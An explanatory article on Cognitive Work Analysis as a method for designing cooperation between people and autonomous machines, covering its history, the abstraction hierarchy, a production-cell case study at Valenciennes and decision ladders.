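# Cognitive Work Analysis as a method for specifying cooperation between people and autonomous machines

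## What Cognitive Work Analysis is and the problem it addresses

Cognitive Work Analysis is a method for studying and designing complex work, such as the work done in hospitals, power stations, military aircraft and automated factories. Analysts first map the limits within which the work has to stay, and only later ask which people or machines could do each part. The method's developers wanted to help people cope with events that no designer had foreseen. Researchers now also use it to work out what a partly autonomous machine must know and do to cooperate with those people.

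The simplest way to introduce such a machine is to list who does what, which works as long as conditions don't change. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) gives a hypothetical case from ambulance dispatch. A machine computes the fastest route to a patient. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a temporary blockage and suggests a detour to the driver. The driver reaches the blockage, sees a way round it across a neighbouring golf course and takes it, and the machine recalculates the route from the ambulance's new direction. A fixed list would have assigned route planning to one person or machine. Here three people and a machine each did part of it, and nobody could have specified those parts in advance because they depended on what someone happened to see or hear.

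A longer list would not solve the problem. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, point out that unforeseen events pose the greatest threat to systems of this kind, because designers cannot supply a ready-made answer and workers have no earlier case to draw on. They cite a field study of an American fire department whose procedures forbade crews to approach a fire from opposite sides, since one crew can push the fire into the other. Yet one firefighter described an incident in which crews used opposing hoses as their main tactic. The department accepted such departures if they served its goals and were unlikely to hurt anyone. Crews could therefore break the rule while still acting on the reasons behind it. A machine programmed only with the rule would have had no basis for going along with them.

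### Origins at Risø

The method grew out of research on nuclear power. In the early 1960s, Jens Rasmussen's group at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark was studying the reliability of reactor equipment. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) reports that the group found accidents still happened even when the hardware was extremely reliable. Rasmussen then examined 29 cases from the nuclear field and 100 from air transport, and found that human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that no one could have written a procedure for. In nearly all cases, the workers could have managed if they had known the actual state of the system. That judgement was made in hindsight, so it explains why the method was developed better than it shows that the method works. Still, it suggests showing workers more about the system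 they control instead of giving them more instructions.

In the 1970s the group began watching people at work. In one study, six professional technicians talked through their reasoning as they traced faults in eight types of instrument. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. Studies like this supplied most of the method's modelling tools.

Rasmussen published his first book on the subject in 1986. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) lists seven dimensions of analysis and describes the designer's job as providing a "resource envelope" within which users can improvise. Rasmussen, Annelise Mark Pejtersen and Len Goodstein gave the fullest account of the approach in a 1994 book. In 1999, Kim Vicente organized it into the five phases that most later work follows.

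Neither book is easy to learn the method from. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, note that readers generally find the 1994 book difficult, and that Vicente's is much more readable but explains many of its ideas through a single simulated thermo-hydraulic system, from which it is hard to generalise. The two books also seem to differ on what belongs in the first model an analyst draws, and their practical advice on building it amounts to little more than "hints". As a result, most people who could apply the method had helped develop it or could apprentice themselves to someone who had. A specification for a machine therefore depends in part on whose version of the method the analyst learned.

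The method has spread despite this. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) applies it to how children use conversational software, and *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) uses it to predict where responsibility for the outcomes of an AI system's activity should lie.

### Constraints, and three ways of analysing work

Analysts apply the method to a sociotechnical system, which consists of the people, machines, rules and surroundings that together get a piece of work done. An actor (some writers say "agent") is anyone or anything that can do part of that work, such as a nurse or a scheduling program. A constraint is a limit on action set by purposes, values, physical laws, resources or abilities. Naikar distinguishes actions that are unacceptable because they defeat the system's purpose from actions that are impossible because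 the equipment cannot support them. Within these limits, many sequences of steps and many strategies remain possible. In *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems*, Lintern (2009) describes the method as founded on the assumption that workers can respond to unanticipated events because the constraints leave them this freedom.

Rasmussen and Vicente sorted methods of work analysis into three kinds: normative, descriptive and formative. For a drive across town, turn-by-turn directions are normative because they specify how the driver should go, and they work well until a road closes. A log of last month's trips is descriptive because it records how drivers actually went, including their shortcuts. A map is the closest everyday equivalent of a formative analysis. It shows which streets connect, which are one-way and where the river is, and the driver chooses the route.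 The word "formative" refers to how people can form work out of the constraints and opportunities in front of them.

The log is a useful starting point for a designer, but it covers only the trips that somebody made, with the vehicles they had. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* calls these two weaknesses event-dependence and device-dependence. It illustrates event-dependence with Edwin Hutchins's step-by-step record of how a US Navy crew worked out their ship's position. On another occasion the ship's gyrocompass failed and the crew reorganised the task considerably, so the record no longer fitted what they did. Device-dependence is the worse problem when the machine is new, because there is hardly any practice to observe yet, and the practice will change once the machine arrives. Naikar and Elix therefore regard descriptive methods as insufficient by themselves and want a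 formative analysis alongside them.

The comparison with a map also shows a weakness of the method. An ordinary road map does not mark a golf course as a possible route. Similarly, a formative model supports improvisation only as far as the analyst has included the relevant features of the surroundings, and deciding what to include takes judgement. The analyst still has to anticipate constraints, but this is easier than anticipating events because constraints are fewer and last longer.

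### The five phases

Each phase deals with a different kind of constraint and has its own modelling tools. The two most common are the abstraction hierarchy, a five-level model running from the system's purpose down to its physical objects, and the decision ladder, a template of the information-processing steps a task may involve.

| Phase | Question | Main tool | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What is the work for, and what is there to do it with? | Abstraction hierarchy | A map of purposes, functions and resources, with the links between them |
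| Control task analysis | What must the system achieve in each recurring situation? | Decision ladder | The control tasks, and the states of knowledge they may call for |
| Strategies analysis | In what ways could an actor achieve it? | Information flow map | The workable strategies, including any that nobody uses yet |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who could do which part, and how could they coordinate? | The earlier models, marked to show the actors | The possible divisions of work among people and machines |
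| Worker competencies analysis | What must the actors be able to do? | Taxonomy of skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour | Requirements for training, interfaces and machines |

The names and groupings of the phases vary. Naikar and Elix call the second phase activity analysis and add a diagram of organisational possibilities to the fourth. Lintern divides the same analysis into six parts. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* renames the last phase "actor competencies analysis", because "worker" suggests only people and the designer also needs to consider how a machine could be made to work with them.

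People and machines thus appear as distinct actors only in the fourth row. The online essay *Cognitive Systems Engineering* opens with Herbert Simon's remark that an ant is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour largely reflects the complexity of its environment. This helps to explain why the actors come so late, since an analyst who begins with the ant will mistake the effects of the terrain for the ant's plans. The environment also limits what any actor can do, however capable, so analysing it first sets the bounds for the later phases.

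The practical reason may matter more for machines. If the analysis starts from what a person and a program can currently do, it takes those abilities for granted and ends with the division of work it started with. Leaving the actors unspecified for three phases lets analysts consider other divisions, and keeps the first model usable after somebody replaces the program. That model also remains usable when something unprecedented happens, whereas a list of tasks is of little help because the actors must first work out their new goal.

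A drawback of this order is that an analyst can get far into the method without considering how any two actors would interact. Researchers who study human–machine cooperation tend to work in the opposite order, starting with what each actor can do.

### The production cell at Valenciennes

Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues (2021), in *Designing human–system cooperation in industry 4.0 with cognitive work analysis*, tried the method on a small automated factory cell in Valenciennes, in northern France. Their work was part of HUMANISM, a three-laboratory project funded by the French national research agency from 2017 to 2021. UPHF, the local university, explains on its project page, *HUMANISM*, that the project arose from a concern that manufacturing systems that organise themselves are efficient but can also produce unexpected and dangerous situations. In its presentation of the project,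 UPHF also warns against designing for a "Magic Human", an operator who observes, decides and acts perfectly whenever the automation needs rescuing.

In the cell, fixed production robots stand along a one-way conveyor, and shuttles on the conveyor carry products from one robot to the next. Each robot emits a digital attraction field. Its pull on a shuttle depends on how far away the robot is, whether it can perform the operation the shuttle's product needs, and how busy it currently is. A slow robot, or one with a long queue, attracts shuttles less, especially from a distance. The shuttles react to these pulls, so no human or electronic dispatcher has to route them.

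This arrangement is easy to implement and copes quickly with many disturbances, but Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues describe drawbacks that earlier studies had found. The arrangement cannot guarantee that the cell will meet its production targets, even on a normal day. Its performance may drop when something goes wrong, and the many fast local interactions make it hard to see why the shuttles behave as they do.

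Two mobile ground robots bring raw components to the production robots and carry finished products away. They can drive themselves to a goal or run under remote control, and they stop and raise an alert when they meet an unexpected obstacle. The designers did not link them to the production robots, so a production robot running short of components cannot request a delivery. The human supervisor has to notice the shortage and send a ground robot.

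The supervisor works between the managers, who set the production plan and the performance criteria, and the machines on the floor. The supervisor chooses the order in which products enter the cell, plans the ground robots' missions and deals with breakdowns or changed objectives. If the shuttles' own choices are not good enough, the supervisor can strengthen or weaken a production robot's field with a slider, or pick a new target for a single shuttle. A software decision support system supplies indicators and simulations to help with these choices.

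A fixed list would assign routing to the shuttles. That would work well enough when a queue builds up at one robot, because the robot's field weakens and shuttles go elsewhere. But if the managers lower the limit on energy use, the limit applies to the whole cell, and a self-organising system built from local attractions cannot easily keep to it. The supervisor then has to take on part of the routing, and how much depends on which robots are consuming most and which products are still waiting. The one-way conveyor makes it impossible to send a shuttle backwards, and the energy limit makes some otherwise feasible production unacceptable. Within these constraints, the supervisor can postpone a demanding product or make a robot that uses a lot of energy less attractive to shuttles.

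In this cell, only the ground robots and the supervisor's four-screen workstation were physically real. The production robots, conveyor and shuttles were emulated by software modelled on an actual teaching cell at the university. The team projected the emulator as a video image and connected it to the ground robots. Testing on the real cell would have taken too long, and the team planned to move there once the design had proved itself. The use of an emulator matters for judging the decision support system, because the system's look-ahead simulations ran on a copy of the same emulator and used the shuttles' own algorithm. They could therefore match the emulated cell more closely than any simulation is likely to match physical machinery.

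The team carried out the first, second and fourth phases. It left out strategies and competencies because it judged that neither could be identified while the system was still prospective. Only after running its experiment did the team propose adding the machine's know-how-to-cooperate, a concept from separate research on human–machine cooperation. The term means the machine's ability to model other actors, draw on their abilities and manage conflicts with them.

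## Modelling the work domain

In the first phase, the analyst describes the work domain, which consists of the purposes, functions and resources that actors work on. The description leaves out what the actors do with them. The main tool of this phase is the abstraction hierarchy, which comes partly from Rasmussen's recordings of people thinking aloud at work. These people switched between thinking about what the equipment was for and what it physically consisted of, as the task demanded. The hierarchy arranges these ways of thinking on five levels.

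### The five levels

Naikar and colleagues explain the levels with the example of a home. The top level is the functional purpose, which covers the reasons the system exists and the limits its surroundings impose on it. A home exists to provide shelter, and its inhabitants also want it to keep them healthy and happy. The council's noise rules are one of the limits. Purposes are lasting, whereas goals change with the situation. In the Valenciennes cell, fulfilling orders is a purpose, while making five products of type L, four of type T and six of type I is a goal for one production run.

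The second level contains values and priority measures. People use these criteria to judge whether they are achieving the purposes and to divide money and time among competing functions. This level matters most when something unexpected happens. For example, a household might want its income to exceed its expenses by $500 a week. In a normal week, the inhabitants can follow simpler rules, such as spending at most $100 on groceries and $80 on recreation. If a large medical bill arrives, those rules no longer help, and the inhabitants have to work back from the $500 to decide what to cut.

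Purpose-related functions, on the third level, are what the system has to accomplish, such as cooking, cleaning or rest. The analyst words them to cover many activities without depending on particular equipment. Boiling pasta is too specific, because it is only one instance of cooking. Novices often put "cooking" on one level and "boiling pasta" on the level below, which adds detail without changing the point of view. Each level should describe the whole home in different terms.

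The fourth level lists object-related processes, which are what the physical objects can and cannot do. For example, the pipes in a dishwasher let water flow at a certain rate. The fifth level lists the physical objects, with their number, appearance and position if these matter.

People easily confuse functions with processes. A process changes only if somebody alters the object, while a function reflects a choice about how to use the process. In a dishwasher, the flow of water is a process, and its functions are washing and rinsing, though in a crisis somebody could drink the water. Some analysts skip the distinction and write the names of objects on the fourth level, which can hide possible uses. For example, Naikar and colleagues describe a pump in nuclear power that circulates fluid during production but can also heat the fluid during start-up. A reader cannot infer the second use from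 the word "pump", and someone improvising would need to know about it.

Researchers disagree about whether there should always be five levels. Rasmussen developed them for process control and manufacturing, and at one stage suspected they were an artefact of thermodynamic systems, but he later became convinced that all five were necessary and sufficient. Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five in every kind of work. Most analysts use five anyway. Some keep Rasmussen's older labels, "abstract function" for the second level and "generalised function" for the third.

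### Reading the links

Lines join entries on neighbouring levels. The lines up from an entry show why it is there, and the lines down show how the system achieves it. In *Work Domain Modeling of Human-Automation Interaction for In-Vehicle Automation* (2024), Lintern and Zhang model driving and give a chain that runs upwards from a map. The map provides route information, which helps with planning the route. Planning makes the trip more efficient, and an efficient trip contributes to the driver's mobility.

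These links connect things with what they make possible, leaving out the steps involved. A model of a home includes the fireplace because it can provide warmth, but doesn't include going down to the basement and lighting it. Vicente recommends nouns for all entries to keep analysts from listing steps. Naikar and colleagues agree in principle but find that nouns can sound contrived to the people who do the work, so they allow verbs and advise keeping a glossary that explains each entry in full.

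They use the same distinction to resolve an apparent conflict between the method's two main books. Vicente says that models of the work domain should not contain activities, but Rasmussen's seem to. In Simon's example of an ant on a beach, Rasmussen would record that the beach allows walking and sleeping, but not the path the ant took, so the two approaches are compatible.

A function usually has several possible means, and an object usually serves several functions. Some means are alternatives, such as a stove and a microwave for cooking, while others are needed together, such as pen and paper for writing. An ordinary line in the diagram looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to record which means are alternatives and which must be combined. Anyone programming a machine to cope with breakdowns needs this distinction, because the inhabitants can still cook with the microwave if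 the stove breaks, but they can't write without the pen.

Published diagrams seldom contain every possible link. Some show only the links that engineers designed into the system, and others show only those that workers used in particular situations. Workers can create new links, so a missing link does not prove that a use is impossible. A designer who gave a machine the diagram as a complete list of permitted uses would reintroduce the rigidity that the method was meant to avoid.

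### Adding parts and wholes

The analyst can extend the hierarchy into a grid, called an abstraction-decomposition space, by adding a second dimension that runs from the whole system through its subsystems to single components. The rows run from purposes at the top to objects at the bottom, and the columns describe the system in increasing detail. For a home, the columns might be the whole house, the kitchen and the dishwasher.

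Naikar and colleagues advise dividing the system into parts and then drawing up a hierarchy for each part. Analysts have sometimes tried to divide the entries in a hierarchy instead, with poor results. An entry such as "cooking" has no obvious parts, and attempts to divide it tend to produce kinds of cooking, steps in cooking or a list of pots.

Few analysts fill the whole grid. Rasmussen found that people tend to think about purposes when they consider the whole system and about physical objects when they consider single components, so the cells along the diagonal are usually the most useful. The other cells are worth filling only if they add something relevant. Even an analyst who wants a single column should sketch the grid first. Otherwise, the analyst can easily mix the priorities of the whole system with those of one component and describe both incompletely.

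### Building and checking the model

Naikar and colleagues set out a nine-step procedure. The analyst first decides what the model is for and how much time and money there is to build it, then chooses its boundary. The boundary should enclose elements that strongly affect each other and exchange a lot of information, and the connections that cross it should be weaker. No boundary is correct in itself, because things outside will always affect things inside. At Valenciennes, the boundary could reasonably include the machines and their supervision and exclude the managers who set the production plan.

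The analyst then considers what makes the system's behaviour predictable. In a nuclear plant, it is mostly physical law, and in a hospital, mostly policies, conventions and people's intentions. A mechanised factory lies between the two. The conveyor at Valenciennes moves one way regardless of what people intend, but managers chose the limit on energy use, so a model built only from engineering drawings would omit that limit.

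The analyst starts with documents and general observation because they take little effort. Policy and planning papers help with the top two levels, operating and training manuals with the functions, and technical manuals with the bottom two. The analyst notes specific facts from these sources, groups them into categories, sorts the categories by level and links them. The analyst then checks the original notes for anything that does not fit.

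The analyst then conducts focused observation and interviews. Workers can provide only part of the information. When their routines are well established, they may no longer think about the constraints behind them, and may explain their habits with reasons that differ from the designers'. Naikar and colleagues therefore recommend also asking engineers, who know what the equipment can do, and managers, who know why the rules exist. Questions about difficult incidents work better than questions about normal days, because people are more likely to consider the constraints explicitly when a routine fails. If the system does not exist yet and no existing system resembles it, a group of experts can explore on paper how it might operate.

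Finally, the analyst shows the model to experts, one portion at a time, and asks whether they agree with the entries and what is missing. The second question is necessary because experts can approve every entry in an incomplete model.

One of Lintern and Zhang's two checks on the finished model concerns its form. Every entry below the top should support something on the level above, and every entry above the bottom should have support from the level below. If a link is missing, either the analyst forgot something or the system lacks it. Lintern and Zhang treated gaps in the system itself as findings. When they modelled partly automated cars, for example, they found nothing in the design to support the productivity that people hope to gain by doing other work at the wheel.

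The other check is whether the entries are true and complete. For this, Lintern and Zhang traced six accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated through their models, to see whether the models could account for what the drivers and the automation had done. They also relied on their own experience as drivers. This is a weaker check than an outside review, because the same people decided what to put in the models and whether anything was missing.

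Passing the check on form proves only that the model is consistent, because an analyst can start from a badly chosen purpose and still link every object to it.

### A small hierarchy for the production cell

The table below is illustrative and differs from the hierarchy the Valenciennes team published. In the table, the cell's purpose is to fulfil orders. The right-hand column follows one chain down to a motor.

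| Level | Some entries for the cell | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Fulfilment of orders, within the managers' limit on energy use | Fulfilment of orders |
| Values and priority measures | Products finished on time; energy used, compared with the limit; safety of people on the floor | Products finished on time |
| Purpose-related functions | Processing of products; routing between robots; supply of components; removal of finished products | Supply of components |
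| Object-related processes | Each robot's operations, speed and energy use; one-way carriage; storage; movement of loads across the floor | Movement of loads across the floor |
| Physical objects | Production robots, conveyor, shuttles, ground robots, stocks of components | Drive motors of a ground robot |

The cell fulfils orders by finishing the right products on time. That requires a steady supply of components, because nearly every operation uses up one unit of a production robot's limited stock. Ground robots, each driven by two motors, move the components across the floor to the production robots. Starting from the motors and repeatedly asking why each thing is needed leads back to the orders.

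The chain also runs diagonally through the grid. Its top three entries concern the whole cell, movement across the floor concerns the ground robots, and a motor is part of one robot. Besides motors, a delivery needs components to deliver, a way of detecting obstacles and an instruction about where to go. All of these are required together, whereas the second ground robot is an alternative to the first.

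Suppose a drive motor fails, disrupting both supply and removal. The remaining robot cannot do everything at once, but the second level provides a way to choose between the two tasks. A production robot that is about to run out of components for an overdue product should probably get the next delivery. If finished products are waiting to leave and would otherwise be late, removing them may come first. A person, or a program with the same information, could work this out without a procedure for a broken motor.

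The model also shows where better cooperation would not help. In the team's production scenario, products of type T need an operation that only one production robot can perform. If that robot breaks down, the cell cannot finish any T product that still needs the operation, however well the supervisor and the machines coordinate. The cell would need a faster repair or a second robot with the same ability.

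The model gives the designer of a machine a first list of what some actor will have to know. For example, whoever sends out the ground robots must know the stock at each production robot, the position of each ground robot and which products are urgent. The list does not determine whether that actor is a person or a program.

### What the published hierarchy decides in advance

The Valenciennes team instead defines the functional purpose as supporting a human in supervising and controlling the manufacturing system and its ground robots. This purpose includes an actor, although the first phase is supposed to leave open who does what. Lower levels of the hierarchy also refer to the human. The functions include the human's understanding of the overall objectives, and the fourth level requires that the supervisor be able to take control of any machine at any time, so the supervisor's authority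 over the machines is already settled in the first phase.

The team's second level includes effectiveness, which it defines as making products that meet customers' requirements on time. If we ask why the cell should do this, the answer from the level above would be to support the supervisor. Surely it is the other way round, and the cell needs a well-supported supervisor so that it can produce things.

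The team's hierarchy covers two systems, and its stated purpose of supporting the supervisor fits only the smaller one, the supervisor's workstation and software. Naikar and colleagues let the aim of the study determine the boundary, and the team aimed to integrate a human with a self-organising system. Supporting the supervisor is therefore a good purpose if the system under study is the workstation and software. But the hierarchy also contains the production machinery and includes criteria for judging it, such as resilience and energy consumption. Naikar and colleagues discuss a similar contrast between a pasteurisation plant, which exists to produce, and the company that owns it, which also has to be safe and profitable.

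If the purpose is to fulfil orders within an energy limit, the supervisor no longer appears at the top level. The managers who set the limit are outside the boundary, so it enters the top level as an external constraint. The second level gains a measure of the cell's energy consumption against the limit. Supervision becomes a function such as balancing output against energy use, and the analyst has to ask how the cell could perform it.

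The supervisor could do this with the existing controls. A program could also do it by weakening the fields of the robots using the most power as consumption approached the limit. Or the production robots might exchange readings and decide which of them should take less work. The fourth phase compares these arrangements, some of which may prove to be bad ideas. Under the team's stated purpose, the arrangements without a supervisor would not come up.

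This change has a drawback. The team's second level also includes the quality of the supervisor's interaction with the system, the supervisor's workload, and the supervisor's situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A hierarchy about orders and energy gives an analyst no reason to protect any of these. The analyst could overlook them and choose a division of work that meets the energy limit by exhausting somebody.

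Part of the solution is to judge workload and awareness later, once there are proposed divisions of work to compare. The analyst can also include acceptable working conditions among the purposes from the start, just as Naikar and colleagues include the inhabitants' wellbeing among the purposes of a home. This protects the people who work in the cell without deciding that one of them must supervise it.

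The team published only one hierarchy, so readers cannot tell whether a different purpose would have led to a different cell. The project had assumed a human supervisor from the start, and its funders and managers may have wanted one whatever the analysis showed. In that case, the analyst can state the requirement as an external constraint, so that readers of the model know someone imposed it and can ask whether it is still necessary.

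### Where automation belongs

The motor in the example is clearly a physical object. The ground robot that contains it is harder to classify, as are the shuttles, because they carry loads and also find their own way to a goal. Analysts disagree about whether to include such machines in the domain model or leave them out until the analysis of actors.

Vicente describes the first phase as modelling the system under control independently of any particular worker or automation, and some readers have concluded that the model should exclude automation. Naikar and colleagues doubt that he meant this, since he and Rasmussen both included categories of staff in some of their models. They suggest including automation because people often have to control it, which makes it part of what they work on, and because people have to reason about whether it is available and what it can do. The model should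 therefore contain the automation's capabilities but not its behaviour in particular situations. They present this as a starting point and say that the question needs more research.

#### Automation inside the model

Lintern and Zhang included both the driver and the automation in their models of the work domain. Their first model, of an ordinary car, lists the driver among the physical resources as a set of senses, limbs and mental processes. The second covers partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. The third covers high automation, in which the car needs no supervision under specified conditions. In the second and third models, they replaced some of the driver's contributions with the automation's. They took the three values they considered, safety, productivity and efficiency, from a review of more than 40 surveys about autonomous vehicles.

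Because the models include the driver and the automation side by side, they show what both depend on. Automatic lane-following needs visible lane markings. Snow can hide the markings from both the sensors and the driver, so the human backup is likely to have trouble just when the automation does. The snow may also have made the road slippery, so a driver who has not been steering must take over as the car's handling changes, without having had a continuous feel for it.

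The models also show that the owner's manual has become more important. Drivers used to learn most new features by trying them or watching other people. With partial automation, the instruction to keep watching the road comes largely from manuals and sales briefings, so safety now depends partly on documents that many people barely read.

In each of the four accidents that Lintern and Zhang mapped onto the model of partial automation, a Tesla's sensors failed to register an obstacle and the driver was not paying attention. In two of them, the car had slowed behind another vehicle and then sped up towards the obstacle when that vehicle changed lanes. Lintern and Zhang acknowledge that four cases are too few to support strong generalisations. The question marks they put on some links to indicate doubtful support for safety are matters of judgement.

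The approach has a more basic limitation. Lintern and Zhang deliberately followed the car industry's strategy of replacing one human function after another, so their models can be used to evaluate that strategy but not to generate new divisions of work. Each diagram also covers only one mode of driving. When the driver switches from partial automation to manual control, neither diagram covers the few seconds of transition.

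#### Automation as a layer

Lintern and Zhang took their step-by-step strategy from Li and Burns (2017), who had studied automated financial trading. In *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*, Li and Burns add a layer to the abstraction hierarchy that maps functions to the trader and to the automation. They do the same with the decision ladder. They aimed to support display design.

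Showing the allocation in a layer lets analysts see the underlying functions separately. If the firm gives the automation more to do, the analyst can redraw the layer and keep the rest. The result resembles the fourth phase, in which analysts colour the hierarchy by actor. However, an analyst who adds the layer too early may treat the current allocation as a fact about trading.

#### Automation outside the model

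A thesis from Delft, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, separates the automation from the work domain. It adapts an approach from display design, where the main question was how to show a complicated domain to a human operator. The thesis extends that question to the automation and proposes that the human and the automation should both work from the same representation of the constraints, which may make the system seem less complex.

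A shared model of the work domain comes closest to a specification for cooperation, because it describes the same constraints to both the person and the machine. If a ground robot and its supervisor both had access to stock levels and order priorities, the supervisor would be more likely to understand why the robot had chosen one delivery over another. The supervisor might still not understand the choice, because two actors can weigh the same information differently, and a fault inside the automation would not appear in a model of the domain outside it.

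Analysts can also treat the automation as a system in its own right and give it a separate hierarchy. This has been tried with a camera, modelling the camera and its automated components separately. The hierarchy showed which components the automation uses for control and what purposes they serve. The analysts also drew a decision ladder, which showed how the automated actions alternate with the user's. A photographer trying to understand why the automation produced an odd result needs some information from both. This approach requires an extra model for each automated component, which would soon become a burden in a large factory.

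#### The shuttles at Valenciennes

If the analyst puts the shuttles' attraction rule in the domain model, a display based on that model can show which robots are attracting a shuttle and how strongly, which would make the shuttles' behaviour easier to understand. But the rule is only one way of routing products. If the designers replaced it, they would have to revise a model that was supposed to outlast such changes. Newcomers to the project might also assume that any routing system had to use attraction fields.

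If the analyst leaves the rule out, the model still contains the one-way conveyor, the operations each robot can perform and the energy each consumes. The model would remain valid if a central scheduler directed the shuttles or if they negotiated with each other. A supervisor whose display was based only on this model could see that a shuttle had passed an idle robot, but not why.

When designing cooperation, it is probably better to include the machines' physical capabilities in the domain model and leave out their decision rules. Any routing method would use the capability to carry a product along the conveyor, but following the strongest field is a way of deciding and belongs with the actors. Since the supervisor must understand and sometimes override those decisions, the designers should model the attraction rule separately and link it to the functions it serves. This takes more work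 than drawing a single diagram, but it lets them change the shuttles' rule without restarting the analysis.

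## Analysing what must be done and the ways of doing it

A model of the work domain shows what the production cell is for and what it contains, but not what has to happen there. Control task analysis describes what the system must achieve in recurring situations, and strategies analysis describes the ways of achieving it. Neither phase specifies whether a person or a machine will do the work.

Analysts define control tasks only for recurring situations, because those are the only ones where they can state the goal in advance. For example, if a production robot stops, other robots have to take over its products. The actors can usually reach the goal in many ways, so a control task is much less restrictive than a procedure.

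*Two Methods for Control Task Analysis* points out that analysts have little procedural guidance for this phase, and published analyses differ a good deal in form.

### Situations and functions

Many analysts begin with a contextual activity template, a grid with work situations on one axis and work functions on the other. A work situation is a recurring time, place or condition, and a work function is a problem that somebody has to deal with, such as keeping the robots supplied.

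Elix and Naikar (2008), in *Designing safe and effective future systems*, drew such a grid for a future uncrewed aircraft that would patrol the seas around Australia. Their situations were mission phases defined by the aircraft's location, such as in the hangar, on the runway or on the way to its search area. The functions included planning the mission, flying and navigating, and identifying targets. For each function, they marked the situations in which it could occur and, among those, the ones in which it typically would.

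The grid below does the same for a few functions of the production cell. The entries are illustrative.

| Work function | Before a run | Normal running | Lowered energy limit | Robot out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering of products | Usual | Possible | Usual | Usual |
| Routing between robots | – | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Supply of components | Possible | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Balancing of output against energy use | Possible | Possible | Usual | Possible |

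A designer who only watched people at work would probably miss the entries marked "possible". One example is balancing output against energy use before a run. A supervisor who schedules the most demanding products first, while the energy limit is still high, will have less to postpone if the managers lower it later. A busy supervisor might never do this, but a planning program could if its designer had let it work before the run starts.

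The columns can overlap. A robot may stop while the energy limit is low, and then neither column alone describes the work. A column for every combination would soon make the grid unmanageable, so the analyst has to choose the combinations that are likely or dangerous enough to study separately.

The Valenciennes team sorted the cell's work mainly by time scale. Its designers then put the controls for short-term work in the middle of the supervisor's field of view and longer-term planning at the sides.

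### The decision ladder

The analyst then examines each work function with a decision ladder. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, developed the ladder from recordings of operators talking while they started up a power plant. The operators mostly stated what they knew, such as what the plant was doing or what had to happen next, and revealed little about how they were reasoning. Rasmussen therefore alternated boxes, which stand for activities that process information, such as observing, with ovals, which stand for the resulting states of knowledge, such as a set of readings. To order them, he assumed that a novice would have to take every step, and he described trained operators by the steps they skipped.

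The full sequence, with each activity and its result taken together, runs as follows:

1. Alert: an actor learns that something calls for attention.
2. Observation: the actor gathers information about it.
3. System state: the actor works out what the information means.
4. Options: the actor predicts the consequences and identifies what could change.
5. Goals: the actor decides which considerations take priority.
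6. Target state: the actor chooses the condition that the system should reach.
7. Task: the actor decides what will bring that condition about.
8. Procedure: the actor works out the necessary steps.
9. Execution: the actor carries them out.

The first three steps form the left leg of the ladder, the next two its top, and the remaining four its right leg.

Filling in a decision ladder for a system that does not exist yet is difficult. When Naikar and two colleagues tried it for a future airborne early-warning aircraft, they wrote sources of information at some steps and tasks at others, so readers had to infer many of the decisions. They also could not list every possible state of knowledge, because these states depend on the situation and are unlimited. Elix and Naikar solved this by writing a question at each step and leaving the answer to whoever faces the situation.

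They found it best to start at the top, with the goal. For flying and navigating, this is "to get to the required destination safely and efficiently". The analyst next asks what an actor would have to understand about the situation to achieve the goal. One resulting question is "What is the effect of the weather on the aircraft's performance?" Answering it requires information about the weather and about the aircraft's behaviour, so the analyst adds a question about each at the observation step. If any of this information could require an immediate response, the analyst also adds a question at the alert step. Options are written as questions beginning "Is it possible...?", such as whether the aircraft can be repositioned, and the corresponding target state as a question beginning "Should...?" The task concerns where the aircraft should go, and the procedure concerns the steps for getting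 it there.

Working back from the goal keeps irrelevant readings out of the ladder. A map display, for example, contains far more than a navigator needs, and an analyst who started from the display would have to check every item. Elix and Naikar also give a simple test for separating observation from system state. A question belongs under observation if one kind of information can answer it.

Elix and Naikar contrast their questions with those in decision-action diagrams, an older tool. In one of those diagrams, the question of whether a feeder is balanced and steady can be answered yes, too high or too low. A question about the effect of the weather has no such list of answers, which suits an unpredictable environment but is less convenient for a software engineer, who still has to decide what form a program's answer should take. They discussed their ladders with the operators of an existing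 patrol aircraft, but acknowledged that the technique still needed validation.

### Shortcuts through the ladder

People who know a job well seldom go through every step of the decision ladder. Rasmussen described two kinds of shortcut, which later writers call shunts and leaps. In a shunt, an activity leads directly to a state of knowledge further along the ladder. For instance, a trained operator glances at a control panel and sees which task is due without reading each instrument. In a leap, one state of knowledge leads to another with no activity in between. For instance, an operator who knows that a tank is too full already knows which valve to close.

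*A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) illustrates such shortcuts with research by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. They conducted more than 150 interviews with fire commanders and other experienced decision makers, and found that they rarely compared alternatives. In one incident, a truck had overturned on a highway and its fuel tank had ruptured. The fire was hot enough to melt road signs, and a member of the public was trying to rescue the driver. Anyone with experience of such fires would expect an explosion and know that the goals were to complete the rescue, put out the fire and block the traffic. The decisions to help with the rescue and to call for foam, police and a rescue unit followed from recognising the situation.

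Algorithms also take shortcuts. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) describe these shortcuts as if-then rules, like those that engineers collected from experts to build the expert systems of the time. A shuttle at Valenciennes follows the strongest field, so it gets from observation to task without identifying the state of the cell, listing options or weighing goals. Because a limit on the whole cell's energy use affects the goals, it has no effect on the shuttles unless somebody changes the fields.

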